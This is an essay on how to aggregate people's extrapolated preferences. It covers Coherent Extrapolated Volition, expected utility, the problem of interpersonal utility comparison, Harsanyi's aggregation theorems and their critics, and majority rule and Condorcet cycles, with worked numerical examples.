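# Summing or averaging extrapolated utilities, and the problem of comparing utilities between people

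## Extrapolated preferences, and why utilities have no common unit

Preference aggregation, which economists and philosophers study as social choice theory, turns what many people want into a single ranking of outcomes. Majority rule ranks one outcome above another when more people prefer it than prefer the other. The sum rule assigns a number to how much each person values each outcome, adds up the numbers for each outcome, and chooses the outcome with the highest total. The sum rule accounts for how much people care, which majority rule ignores, but it needs everyone's numbers in the same unit, and the standard theory of preference does not supply one.

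The same problem comes up for wants that people do not have yet. People ask for things out of ignorance or haste, so merging their wants as they stand may serve them badly. One could instead merge their extrapolated preferences, which are what each person would want after certain improvements, such as knowing more and reasoning for longer. In a well-known version of this idea, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a machine far more intelligent than people should start out by acting on the extrapolated wishes of humankind.

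### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a single person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. There are several ways to describe what went wrong: Fred is disappointed; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently; he wanted whichever box held the diamond; and he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and the want behind it Fred's volition.

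The last of those descriptions is the useful one here because it gives a procedure. We imagine an improved version of the person and ask what that version would choose, as we do all the time in ordinary life. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because your friend would ask for it after looking inside. The page lists three ways to improve someone, which are more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge (with, to some degree, more self-control). Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop after seeing how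 much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

Extrapolation can do much more than fill in missing facts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He also concedes that the result becomes less reliable the further one extrapolates, and he offers three rough measures. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, from "Fred would agree at once" to "Fred would find it incomprehensible". Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. When ordinary people extrapolate each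 other's wishes, Yudkowsky wants them to go only a very short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer.

Even if all of this works and we know what each person would want, those wants will conflict in places, and somebody has to choose a rule for merging them. Yudkowsky's own rule relies on strong and settled agreement, and he says it is not simply a majority vote. To add people's wants together, we first need to express them as numbers.

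### From gambles to numbers

A person might prefer outcome A to outcome B and B to outcome C. Their choices between gambles can show whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C, which the ranking alone does not show. A gets the number 10 and C the number 0, both chosen arbitrarily. The person then chooses between B for certain and a gamble with some chance of A and otherwise C. They take the gamble if the chance of A is very high and B if it is very low. At some chance in between, they are indifferent. If that chance is 80%, B gets the number 8.

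John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this procedure works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives their conditions, or axioms, in modern form (a gamble here includes the special case of getting one outcome for sure):

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if the person likes the first of three gambles at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, then also the first at least as much as the third.
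- Continuity: for any three gambles in descending order, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

If someone's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function u, one number per outcome, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

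EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The formula depends heavily on independence. Suppose a coin flip decides between B and C. The person values B the same as an 80% chance of A, so by independence, replacing B with that gamble makes the coin flip no better or worse. The result is a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, which is worth 4 on the scale. The formula also gives 4, as half of 8 plus half of 0.

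We chose the 10 and the 0 arbitrarily. If we multiply every utility by a positive number k and add a constant c, the expected utility of any gamble changes from EU to k·EU + c, because the probabilities sum to 1. If one gamble had a higher expected utility than another before, it still does. The new numbers therefore represent the same preferences over all gambles, and by the theorem, no other changes to the numbers have this property. The utility function is said to be "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that its zero point and unit are both arbitrary.

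The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility scales to temperature scales. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, and on either scale the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25. Ratios between differences in utility also stay the same when we change the scale, so B lies eight tenths of the way from C up to A for our person whatever numbers we use. But the comparison fails when we want to add up different people's utilities. Anyone can work out the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers in the same bath, but two people's choices between gambles give us nothing we can measure on both of their scales.

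### Three people and three outcomes

Let Persons 1 and 2 both have the preferences just described. Person 3 ranks the outcomes the other way round, C first and A last, and regards B as equal to a 90% chance of C and a 10% chance of A. If we write everyone's worst outcome as 0 and best as 10, we get this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
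| Total | 20 | 25 | 10 |

B wins under the sum rule and looks like a sensible compromise, but this result depends on the scale we chose for Person 3's utilities. We could also write them as 0, 180 and 200, and Person 3 would accept and refuse the same gambles. The totals would then be 20 for A, 196 for B and 200 for C, so C would win. If we wrote them as 0, 0.9 and 1, the totals would be 20, 16.9 and 1, and A would win.

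If we multiply Person 3's numbers by a positive number s, the totals become 20 for A, 16 + 9s for B and 10s for C. A wins when s is below 4/9, B wins when s is between 4/9 and 16, and C wins when s is above 16. The winner therefore depends on s, and nobody's preferences contain any information about s. Adding a constant, however, doesn't change the ranking, because adding 100 to each of Person 3's numbers raises all three totals by 100.

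Choosing s means deciding how much of a gain to Person 3 makes up for a given loss to Person 1. Economists call this kind of judgement an interpersonal comparison, and a person's weight is the number we multiply their utility by before adding. Setting s = 1 is also a decision about weights, not a neutral default, even though everyone's numbers in the table run from 0 to 10. This popular choice is called range scaling, and it can't be derived from people's preferences between gambles.

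Recommending B does not require an exact value of s. The upper limit for B is 36 times the lower one, so it would be enough to show, even very roughly, that Person 3's stake is neither tiny nor enormous next to the others'. But the three utility functions do not support even that rough claim.

Majority rule avoids the question. Persons 1 and 2 prefer A to both B and C, so A beats each rival by two votes to one, whatever s is. But A would still beat B two to one if B were at 9.99 for Persons 1 and 2 instead of 8, even though moving from A to B would then lose each of them only a thousandth of the distance between their best and worst outcomes, and would gain Person 3 nine tenths of theirs. Calling A the worse choice in that case means treating those distances as comparable, which is again a judgement about weights. Many people will want to make some such judgement, and majority rule has no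 place for it.

### Totals and averages

Some people prefer averaging utilities to adding them. If the same people exist in every outcome, this doesn't change the choice, because averaging divides each total by the same number. In the example, the averages are about 6.7, 8.3 and 3.3, so B still ranks first.

The two rules can disagree when the number of people counted varies. Suppose outcome D gives Persons 1 to 3 exactly what B gives them and also contains a fourth person, whose utility is 4. The total rises from 25 to 29, so the sum rule favours D, but the average falls from 8.3 to 7.25, so averaging favours B. The choice of zero point, which made no difference when the number of people was fixed, now also affects the ranking, even though it doesn't change Person 4's preferences. Subtracting 5 from all of Person 4's utilities turns the 4 into −1, so D's total becomes 24 and the sum rule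 favours B. Adding 5 instead turns it into 9, so D's average becomes 8.5 and averaging favours D.

This is a dispute in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. A merging rule can mostly avoid it by fixing the list of people whose wants count. Arbital fixes the list by asking what currently existing humans would want. The rule then takes future people into account through what present people want for them. With the list fixed, everything that follows about adding applies equally to averaging.

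### Preference and happiness

The numbers in the table record what a person would choose, not what she would feel. The word "utility" also has an older meaning, which makes all this look stranger than it is. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used it to mean something close to felt pleasure and the absence of pain. But people's choices can depend on things other than their own feelings. A parent may give up a good deal now so that her children do well after her death. Her utility function ranks the outcomes in which they do well higher, though she will not be alive to feel anything. A patient may prefer to hear a bad diagnosis even though it will make him unhappier.

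Utility is also not something that people pursue in addition to the things they want. The entry *utility function* on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, gives the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream. The agent wants the ice cream, and the utility number measures how strongly it pursues ice cream relative to the other things it pursues. Because the measure is relative, it is internal to one agent, and doubling all of that agent's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged.

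People disagree about whether utilities measure anything beyond preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes psychological realists, who hold that a utility function corresponds to a real quantity such as strength of desire, from formalists, who regard it as a convenient way to write preferences down. Many mid-twentieth-century decision theorists were formalists, and so are many economists today. For a formalist, the claim that Person 3 wants C more than Person 1 wants A has no content until someone sets a convention for comparing them. A realist can say that the claim is true or false, but needs evidence beyond choices between gambles, because those choices would be the same either way. Introspection might help, since some realists allow it as evidence about one's own utilities, but if Persons 1 and 3 both report wanting something "very badly", we still have to show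 that they mean the same amount.

If pleasure and pain are quantities in the brain, scientists might some day be able to compare them across people, and one could then add them up. This is a coherent goal, but it differs from merging what people would want on reflection, because the parent's wish for her children would count only so far as it affects what somebody feels.

### What better information can repair

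Suppose that Person 3 in the earlier example ranks A last because of a mistaken belief that A would close the only nearby hospital. After learning that it would not, Person 3 still places the imagined closure at 0 and C at 10, but moves the real A up to 7. This is a true change of preference, since Person 3 now accepts and refuses different gambles. With the other numbers unchanged, the totals are 27 for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. The winner changes from B to A because Person 3 has corrected a factual mistake, which is surely the right sort of reason.

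Multiplying Person 3's corrected numbers by s again gives totals of 20 + 7s for A, 16 + 9s for B and 10s for C. A wins when s is below 2, B when s is between 2 and 16, and C when s is above 16. Correcting the error moves one of the two switching points from 4/9 to 2, but it does not determine s.

Extrapolated people would know a great deal about each other's minds, but that might not be enough to compare their utilities. If the realists are right, there may be a fact about how the utilities compare, which these people might discover. If the formalists are right, no such fact exists, and even the best-informed people could only agree on a convention. Each person might form an opinion about how much weight the others deserve, but that opinion would change the person's own ranking of A, B and C. It would therefore be part of that person's utility function, which would still have an arbitrary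 unit.

Summing or averaging extrapolated utilities also assumes that the improved people have utility functions. Actual people often violate the axioms this requires. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and no assignment of numbers fits those preferences. It suggests, among other things, working out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depends heavily on how one explains the circularity, the page suggests simpler kinds of help, such as offering all three toppings at once and seeing which the person takes. Some departures from the axioms may not be errors, and more knowledge need not remove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists goods that resist comparison, and a dislike of risk that the expected utility formula cannot express, among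 the main challenges to the view that every rational person maximizes expected utility.

Sometimes extrapolation would make the missing unit irrelevant. If Person 3 learned enough to prefer A to both of the others, A would have the highest total for every positive s. Arbital predicts such agreement on some large matters, such as not wanting a machine to turn us into paperclips, which hardly anyone would want, but not on pizza toppings or on every moral question. For the remaining conflicts, it gives the example of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind and there is no kind that both like. It suggests bringing a juice that one person likes and the other is "meh" about, and using a coin flip or something similar to decide which person gets a juice they like. "Meh" could mean that the juice is middling among those the person might have had, which their own choices between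 gambles would settle. It could also mean that this person would mind less than the other would, but neither person's choices can establish that.

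## 1932 to 1955: Robbins's objection and Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

In the early 1930s, many English economists thought economics gave a reason to move money from the rich to the poor. They applied the "law of diminishing marginal utility" (the more we have of something, the less we value one more unit of it) to income as a whole, and concluded that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. A transfer would then raise total utility as long as it did not reduce production much. Robbins (1932), in *Significance of Economic Science*, accepted the law for a single person but denied that it implies anything about two people.

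Economists can explain why a customer buys a loaf for sixpence by looking at how the customer and the baker each rank the loaf against other uses of the money. They don't need to know which of the two gets more satisfaction from the sale, and Robbins argued that they had no way to find out. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. Robbins saw no similar test for whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Asking them may not settle it, because each may claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and A can't observe B's mind by introspection.

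Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilization who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call this claim hateful but could not show that it is false. He concluded that the usual assumption, that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction, is a convention. He favoured the convention and thought modern societies built on any other would be unstable, but he objected to economists presenting it as a finding. He added that even a proven rise in total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to bring it about, though economists were free to hold ethical views.

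Robbins was right that choices alone cannot settle how one person's utility compares with another's. His stronger claim, that no evidence could bear on the question, is harder to defend. We have only indirect evidence about other people's minds, but we still form opinions about who would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. Harsanyi (2008) uses this example in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and replies that such opinions can easily be wrong without being meaningless. He concedes that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really greatly enjoy it or deceive themselves.

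### The impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi defended everyday comparisons and also argued for adding utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken this adding for granted, and they credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), he went against the prevailing views of his time when he based a theory of social welfare on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice between gambles.

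His first argument appeared in a short paper, Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*. Imagine an observer who must choose an outcome for a society of n people without knowing which of them they will be. The observer has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, and takes on that person's tastes along with their circumstances. Each outcome is then a gamble over whose life the observer gets. If the observer's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of outcome x is

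(1/n) × [V(x, 1) + V(x, 2) + … + V(x, n)]

where V(x, i) is the observer's utility for being person i in outcome x. So an impartial chooser ranks outcomes by an average.

The averaged numbers are the observer's, and Harsanyi connects them to people's own utilities by assuming that the observer respects everyone's tastes. When imagining life as Person 3, the observer ranks gambles exactly as Person 3 does. The observer's numbers for being Person 3 are therefore Person 3's own utilities, multiplied by some positive number and shifted by a constant. The multiplier is Person 3's weight, the s that we could not determine in the earlier example of three people and three outcomes.

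We can now find s by asking the observer to choose between two coin flips. In the first, outcome A happens, and the coin decides whether the observer is Person 1, who likes A best, or Person 3, who likes it least. In the second, outcome C happens, and the coin decides between the same two people, but now Person 3 likes the outcome best and Person 1 likes it least. If the observer is indifferent, s is 1 on the scale that gives everyone's best outcome 10 and worst outcome 0. If the observer prefers the second coin flip, s is above 1.

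This gives us a unit, but the observer chose it, and a second observer might choose differently. Harsanyi thought the two would agree if they knew enough. He argued that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, but that the psychological laws by which these causes produce tastes are the same for everyone. An observer who knew the laws could work out how much utility anyone would get from any situation. In practice we have only rough estimates of these laws, which is why, according to Harsanyi, our comparisons go wrong.

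The philosopher John Broome objected in the 1990s that a cause of a preference is not the same as an object of preference. Suppose Ann loves quiet because she grew up on a farm, and Ben loves crowds because he grew up in a city. Both accept that Ben would love quiet if he had had Ann's childhood. They can still disagree about whether it is better to grow up on a farm and live somewhere quiet or to grow up in a city and live among crowds. They can use psychological laws to predict what each person would want after a given upbringing, but the observer has to choose between whole combinations of upbringing and surroundings. A psychological realist, unlike a formalist, can reply that the laws also determine how much utility each combination produces.

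### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument does without the observer. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins by granting that critics had defeated the naive idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities that we can measure and compare by intuition. He then derives a sum from premises that do not mention comparisons between people at all:

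- Each individual's preferences between gambles obey the expected utility axioms.
- The merged ranking of gambles obeys them too.
- If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is the merged ranking.

The third premise is a weak form of the Pareto condition. It follows from the three premises that some utility function v for the merged ranking has the form

v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

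where the u's are the individuals' utility functions and the a's and b are fixed numbers. To make sure that all the weights can be positive, we need a stronger Pareto condition: if nobody is worse off by their own preferences and somebody is better off, the merged ranking must prefer the change.

A case with two people shows where the adding comes from. Ann and Ben are both ill, and each cares only about their own treatment. We write each person's utility as 1 with treatment and 0 without. Consider two coin flips. In one, heads means that only Ann gets treated and tails means that only Ben does. In the other, heads means that both get treated and tails that neither does. Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of treatment and so has Ben, so both of them are indifferent. By the third premise, the merged ranking must be indifferent as well, which means that

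½v(only Ann) + ½v(only Ben) = ½v(both) + ½v(neither)

If we set v(neither) to 0, the value of treating both people is the value of treating only Ann plus the value of treating only Ben: v(both) = v(only Ann) + v(only Ben).

The same argument works for partial benefits. Suppose a weaker treatment gives Ann a utility of 0.5 and Ben 0.3. Both are indifferent between this and a gamble with a 50% chance that only Ann gets the full treatment, a 30% chance that only Ben does, and a 20% chance that neither does. So the merged utility of the weaker treatment must be 0.5 × v(only Ann) + 0.3 × v(only Ben). This is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities, with weights v(only Ann) and v(only Ben).

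Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves the general case with linear algebra. The proof starts from a gamble that gives every outcome the same probability, and considers small shifts in the probabilities that leave every individual's expected utility unchanged. By the third premise, such a shift must also leave the merged expected utility unchanged. The proof then uses the standard lemma that a linear function is a weighted sum of several others if it is zero wherever they are all zero.

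The premises do not determine the weights. In the example with Ann and Ben, they leave open whether treating Ann is worth as much as treating Ben or a thousand times as much. In the earlier example with Persons 1 to 3, setting s to 0.1, 1 or 20 makes the winner A, B or C respectively, and each resulting ranking satisfies every premise. Requiring equal weights does not help while each person's unit is arbitrary, and fixing the units by range scaling would be an extra premise. Sometimes we cannot even infer the weights from the merged ranking. Persons 1 and 2 have identical preferences, so weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

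Still, the theorem excludes any rule that gives extra value to outcomes in which people do equally well, beyond what those people themselves want. In *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) count three defences of adding utilities in Harsanyi's work: the observer argument, the theorem, and an argument from separability, which is roughly the idea that people whom a choice does not affect should have no influence on it.

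### Fair lotteries

Suppose there is only one dose of the medicine, and treating Ann is exactly as good as treating Ben. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi that tossing a coin for the dose would be better than giving it to Ann, because the toss gives Ben a fair chance. But a merged ranking that obeys the expected utility axioms must rank the coin toss and giving Ann the dose equally. Under such a ranking, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes, so a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them.

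This objects to the second premise, since Ann and Ben may each have ordinary preferences. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that anyone who acts for other people should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than in private life. The economist Amartya Sen replied that higher standards need not include the independence axiom. Sen seems right, since the dispute was about whether that axiom suits a merged ranking.

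A better argument for Harsanyi starts after the toss. Once the coin has come up for Ann, she is certain to get the medicine. If a coin flip is better than a certainty, we should toss again, and then again. To avoid this, we have to count "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ann simply gets the medicine". The expected utility axioms allow this, and the toss can then be better than simply giving Ann the medicine. But under the third premise, fairness matters only if Ann or Ben cares about it. People who thought longer might well come to care about fair procedures, and the sum would then include that want. Anyone who thinks fairness matters regardless of what people want has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

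The first pair of coin flips raises a similar problem. In one gamble exactly one person gets treated, and in the other Ann and Ben share the same fate. Many people would prefer the shared fate because the result is then always equal, but the theorem treats the two gambles as equally good.

### What the numbers measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that the theorem shows how to represent a ranking, not that anyone's welfare has been added up. The numbers come from people's choices between gambles, which may depend partly on their attitude to risk. Suppose welfare is a real quantity w, and everyone is cautious about it, so each person chooses between gambles by the expected value of √w. In one outcome Ann has a welfare of 100 and Ben has 0. In another each has 36. Total welfare is 100 in the first and 72 in the second. With equal weights, the merged ranking puts the second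 outcome higher, because √36 + √36 = 12 is more than √100 + √0 = 10. The ranking maximizes a sum, as Harsanyi said it would, but not the sum of welfare that a utilitarian such as Bentham had in mind.

This is less damaging if the aim is to merge preferences rather than maximize welfare, because the theorem is still based on what people would choose. But it weakens one attraction of the sum rule, which is that the sum accounts for how much people care. A utility derived from gambles may be high because the person cares a lot or because the person dislikes risk.

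Hosoya gives conditions that would close this gap. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt described a utility function based on the strength of improvements instead of gambles. Its differences match judgements such as "going from x to y is a bigger improvement than going from z to w". Charles Harvey later proved a counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem for these utilities. Its main premise is that if two improvements are equally strong for every individual, they are equally strong in the merged judgement. Hosoya proves that, under some further technical conditions, if one merged ranking satisfies the premises of both theorems, each person's gamble-based and improvement-based utility functions must be the same apart from zero point and unit.

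An example with money shows why. Suppose Ann's utility for x pounds is √x when we measure it by gambles, and x when we measure it by strength of improvement. Some fixed improvement for Ben is worth 1 on the gamble scale. By the sum of the gamble utilities, it exactly makes up for Ann falling from 1 pound to 0, from 4 pounds to 1, or from 9 to 4. For the sum of the improvement utilities to agree, Ben's improvement would have to be worth 1, 3 and 5 at the same time, which is impossible.

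One could take this result as proof that gambles do measure how much people care. Hosoya instead suspects that Harsanyi's third premise is much stronger than it looks. When a gamble affects only Ann, that premise requires the merged ranking to reflect exactly her level of caution. Hosoya thinks a person acting for society might reasonably be more cautious than she is. This seems hard to settle without already having a view on whether other people may overrule Ann's choices about her own risks. Either way, Ann and Ben still have no shared unit, because Alt's utilities also have an arbitrary zero point and unit.

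### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and its premises come into conflict when people disagree about them, as real people do. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave a well-known example in 2004, in which two men are about to fight a duel and each is confident that he will win. Suppose each man gives winning a utility of 10, calling off the duel 6, and losing 0, and thinks he has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects a utility of 8 from the duel and prefers to fight, so by the Pareto condition we should let them. But one of them will lose, so with equal weights the total utility is 10 if they fight and 12 if they don't, whoever wins.

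Unequal weights do not solve the problem. Suppose Carl can make a side bet that gains him 1 unit of utility if he wins the duel and costs him 2 if he loses. He thinks he has an 80% chance of winning, so he expects to gain 0.4. Dan does not care about the bet, but adding a trivial benefit for him would make both men prefer it. If the merged ranking uses a 50% chance of winning for each man, Carl's expected loss is 0.5, so the bet ranks below no bet even though both men want it. Matching Carl's preferences on every such bet requires using his 80% estimate, while matching Dan's preferences on his own bets requires putting Carl's chance at 20%. The ranking cannot use both estimates, so one man must get no weight. Philippe Mongin proved a general result of this kind in 1995. When people's beliefs and utilities differ enough, the premises allow either no merged ranking or only one that follows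 a single person, depending on the form of the Pareto condition.

Mongin called agreements like the one about the duel "spurious unanimity", since Carl and Dan agree to fight only because they disagree about the facts. Extrapolation seems well suited to removing such agreements, because if both men knew who would win, one of them would refuse to fight.

Often even an extrapolated person could not know the result, and could only have better evidence about it. Two people who start from the same probabilities and update correctly on the same evidence end up with the same probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem applies again. If they start from different probabilities, they may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Plenty of evidence will usually bring them close together, provided neither has ruled out the truth from the start. But there may be little evidence about a choice that people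 make only once, such as how to reshape a whole society. Extrapolation with shared information therefore removes disagreement about probabilities only on questions that evidence can settle, though it reduces disagreement on the others.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler offered a remedy that does not depend on agreement. They applied the Pareto condition only to gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts. The merged utility is then still a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the merged probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. The merged ranking will sometimes reject what everyone wants, as it should with the duel, but this drawback seems worth accepting. The remedy requires weights for people's beliefs as well as for their utilities.

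### Preferences about being someone else

Economists and philosophers have looked for a common unit for different people's utilities in preferences like those of Harsanyi's observer, which compare being one person with being another. Agnes, for example, may prefer being Agnes and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) examines whether these "extended preferences" can support comparisons that most of us regard as obvious, such as that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. If everyone had the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi believed, we could take these comparisons directly from them. But people disagree about which lives are better, so we have to combine their extended preferences first.

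Suppose one life counts as at least as good as another only when everyone's extended preferences agree that it is. A single person who thinks education is a curse would then stop us from ranking an educated life above an otherwise similar uneducated one. In any sizeable country, someone would dissent about almost every pair of lives. More knowledge would not necessarily help, since Greaves and Lederman already assume the preferences are rational and fully informed.

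They then prove that any rule meeting some mild conditions has the same problem. The merged ranking must follow unanimous strict preferences, and if it ranks x above y and y above z, it must rank x above z. How it ranks two lives must depend only on how people rank those two lives. It must treat people alike, though it may give Annie's opinion extra weight on her own life if it does the same for Ben on his. And it must work for a wide variety of preferences. Any rule that meets these conditions gives everyone a veto, so if one person thinks that life x is better than life y, the merged ranking cannot put y above x. The result is related to Arrow's theorem of 1951, but it applies even to rankings that leave some pairs of lives unranked.

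Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that a comparison of two lives may depend only on people's views of those two lives. The simplest rule that violates this condition scores each life by its position in each person's ranking. They reject it because anyone willing to rely on positions in this way could use positions in people's ordinary preferences and would not need extended ones. They are more hopeful about the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the overall ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings, but they do not have the version they would need, one that works with utilities. They also think the whole approach fails for other reasons.

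I would expect the same gap to open again even if someone found such a version.

Harsanyi's theorem applies to extended preferences too. Greaves and Lederman note that if those preferences and the merged ranking all obey the expected utility axioms, and the merged ranking also satisfies a Pareto condition, then the merged utility is a weighted sum of people's extended utilities. They see this as a harmless restriction on the form of the rule. But we still have to choose the weights, and we turned to extended preferences to find them.

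### Counting noticeable steps

Another idea is to look for a natural unit in perception. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, and treated these increases as equal for everyone. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses this idea to defend comparisons against economists who reject them. If Ann can notice 20 steps between her worst and best outcomes and Ben can notice 50, then Ben's whole range counts for two and a half times as much as Ann's.

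This gives a unit that experiments might measure, but it is less clear that it is the right one. Ben may just be better at telling his feelings apart, as some people are better at telling shades of blue apart, which would not mean that more is at stake for him. The method also measures happiness, not preference. We could count noticeable steps of preference instead, but a person who could think for as long as they liked might detect ever smaller differences between outcomes. The number of steps would then depend on how far we had extrapolated each person.

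### Rough comparisons

We may not need an exact unit to compare utilities between people. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, a question hardly anyone needs a precise scale to answer. He therefore proposed using a range of weights and ranking one outcome above another only if its total is higher for every set of weights in the range.

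In the example with Persons 1 to 3, B wins whenever Person 3's weight s is between 4/9 and 16, so knowing that s is in that range is enough to choose B. If we know only that s is between 0.2 and 5, B beats C throughout that range, but A beats B at 0.2 and loses to it at 5, so we cannot rank A and B. The method therefore leaves some pairs unranked, but far fewer than if we ranked outcomes only when everyone agreed.

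We still need some reason to believe in the limits. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, starts with clear cases. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off by any standard. Pivato's more interesting argument is about comparisons within one life. People say they enjoy playing the piano more than they did as teenagers. They save money because they expect to get more from it later, and they decide whether to get education or therapy that may change what they want. These comparisons are between minds with different memories, tastes and beliefs, so Pivato regards them as a kind of interpersonal comparison. If people can compare their own past and future selves, it would be odd if they could never compare two other minds.

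A sceptic can reply that we can remember our own past but not anyone else's, and that memory is often wrong. But Pivato's argument needs only limited accuracy. Suppose each person can reliably compare minds close to their own. The range of minds Ann can compare may overlap with a neighbour's range, and the neighbour's with Ben's, so a chain of short comparisons connects Ann to Ben. Pivato shows how to join these local comparisons into a general system, provided they meet certain consistency conditions. For example, two chains between the same people must not lead to opposite conclusions.

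Extrapolation makes this harder in one respect, because a person who has learned and reflected for a very long time may have a mind very different from any that people can now compare with their own. Pivato's framework can use the preferences people would have if they were perfectly informed and infinitely intelligent, but he calls such omniscience dubious. The chain of comparisons would have to run through the intermediate stages of the extrapolation, with the person at each stage comparing themselves with who they were at the stage before, and small errors could add up.

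## 1951 to 1977: Majority voting, Arrow's theorem and what comparisons add

Anyone who distrusts even rough comparisons between people can fall back on majority rule, which needs none. The case for it is strong when there are only two outcomes. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between outcomes x and y that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result (x wins, y wins or a tie) whatever people prefer.
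- It treats people alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap preferences.
- It treats the outcomes alike, so if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- It responds to changes of mind. If x is winning or tied, and someone then moves in favour of x while nobody moves against it, x wins.

Because the rule treats people alike, the result depends only on how many people prefer each option. Suppose the numbers are equal. If everyone reverses their preference, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But the rule also treats the options alike, so the result must reverse. Only a tie meets both requirements. If someone who was indifferent now prefers x, x wins by the last condition, and it keeps winning as its lead grows.

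May's conditions mention only who prefers which outcome, so they leave out how much people care without giving a reason for doing so.

### Cycles

Majority rule runs into trouble as soon as there is a third outcome. Suppose Kim, Lee and Max rank three outcomes from best to worst as follows:

- Kim: A, B, C
- Lee: B, C, A
- Max: C, A, B

Kim and Max prefer A to B, Kim and Lee prefer B to C, and Lee and Max prefer C to A, so every outcome loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the three people vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins.

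Cycles are fairly rare with three people and three outcomes. Each person can rank the outcomes in six ways without ties, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. Twelve of these produce a cycle, a chance of about 5.6% if all combinations are equally likely. In 1968, the political scientists Richard Niemi and Herbert Weisberg calculated the chance that a very large group with random rankings has no outcome that beats every other. It is about 9% with three outcomes, 25% with five and 49% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of outcomes grows.

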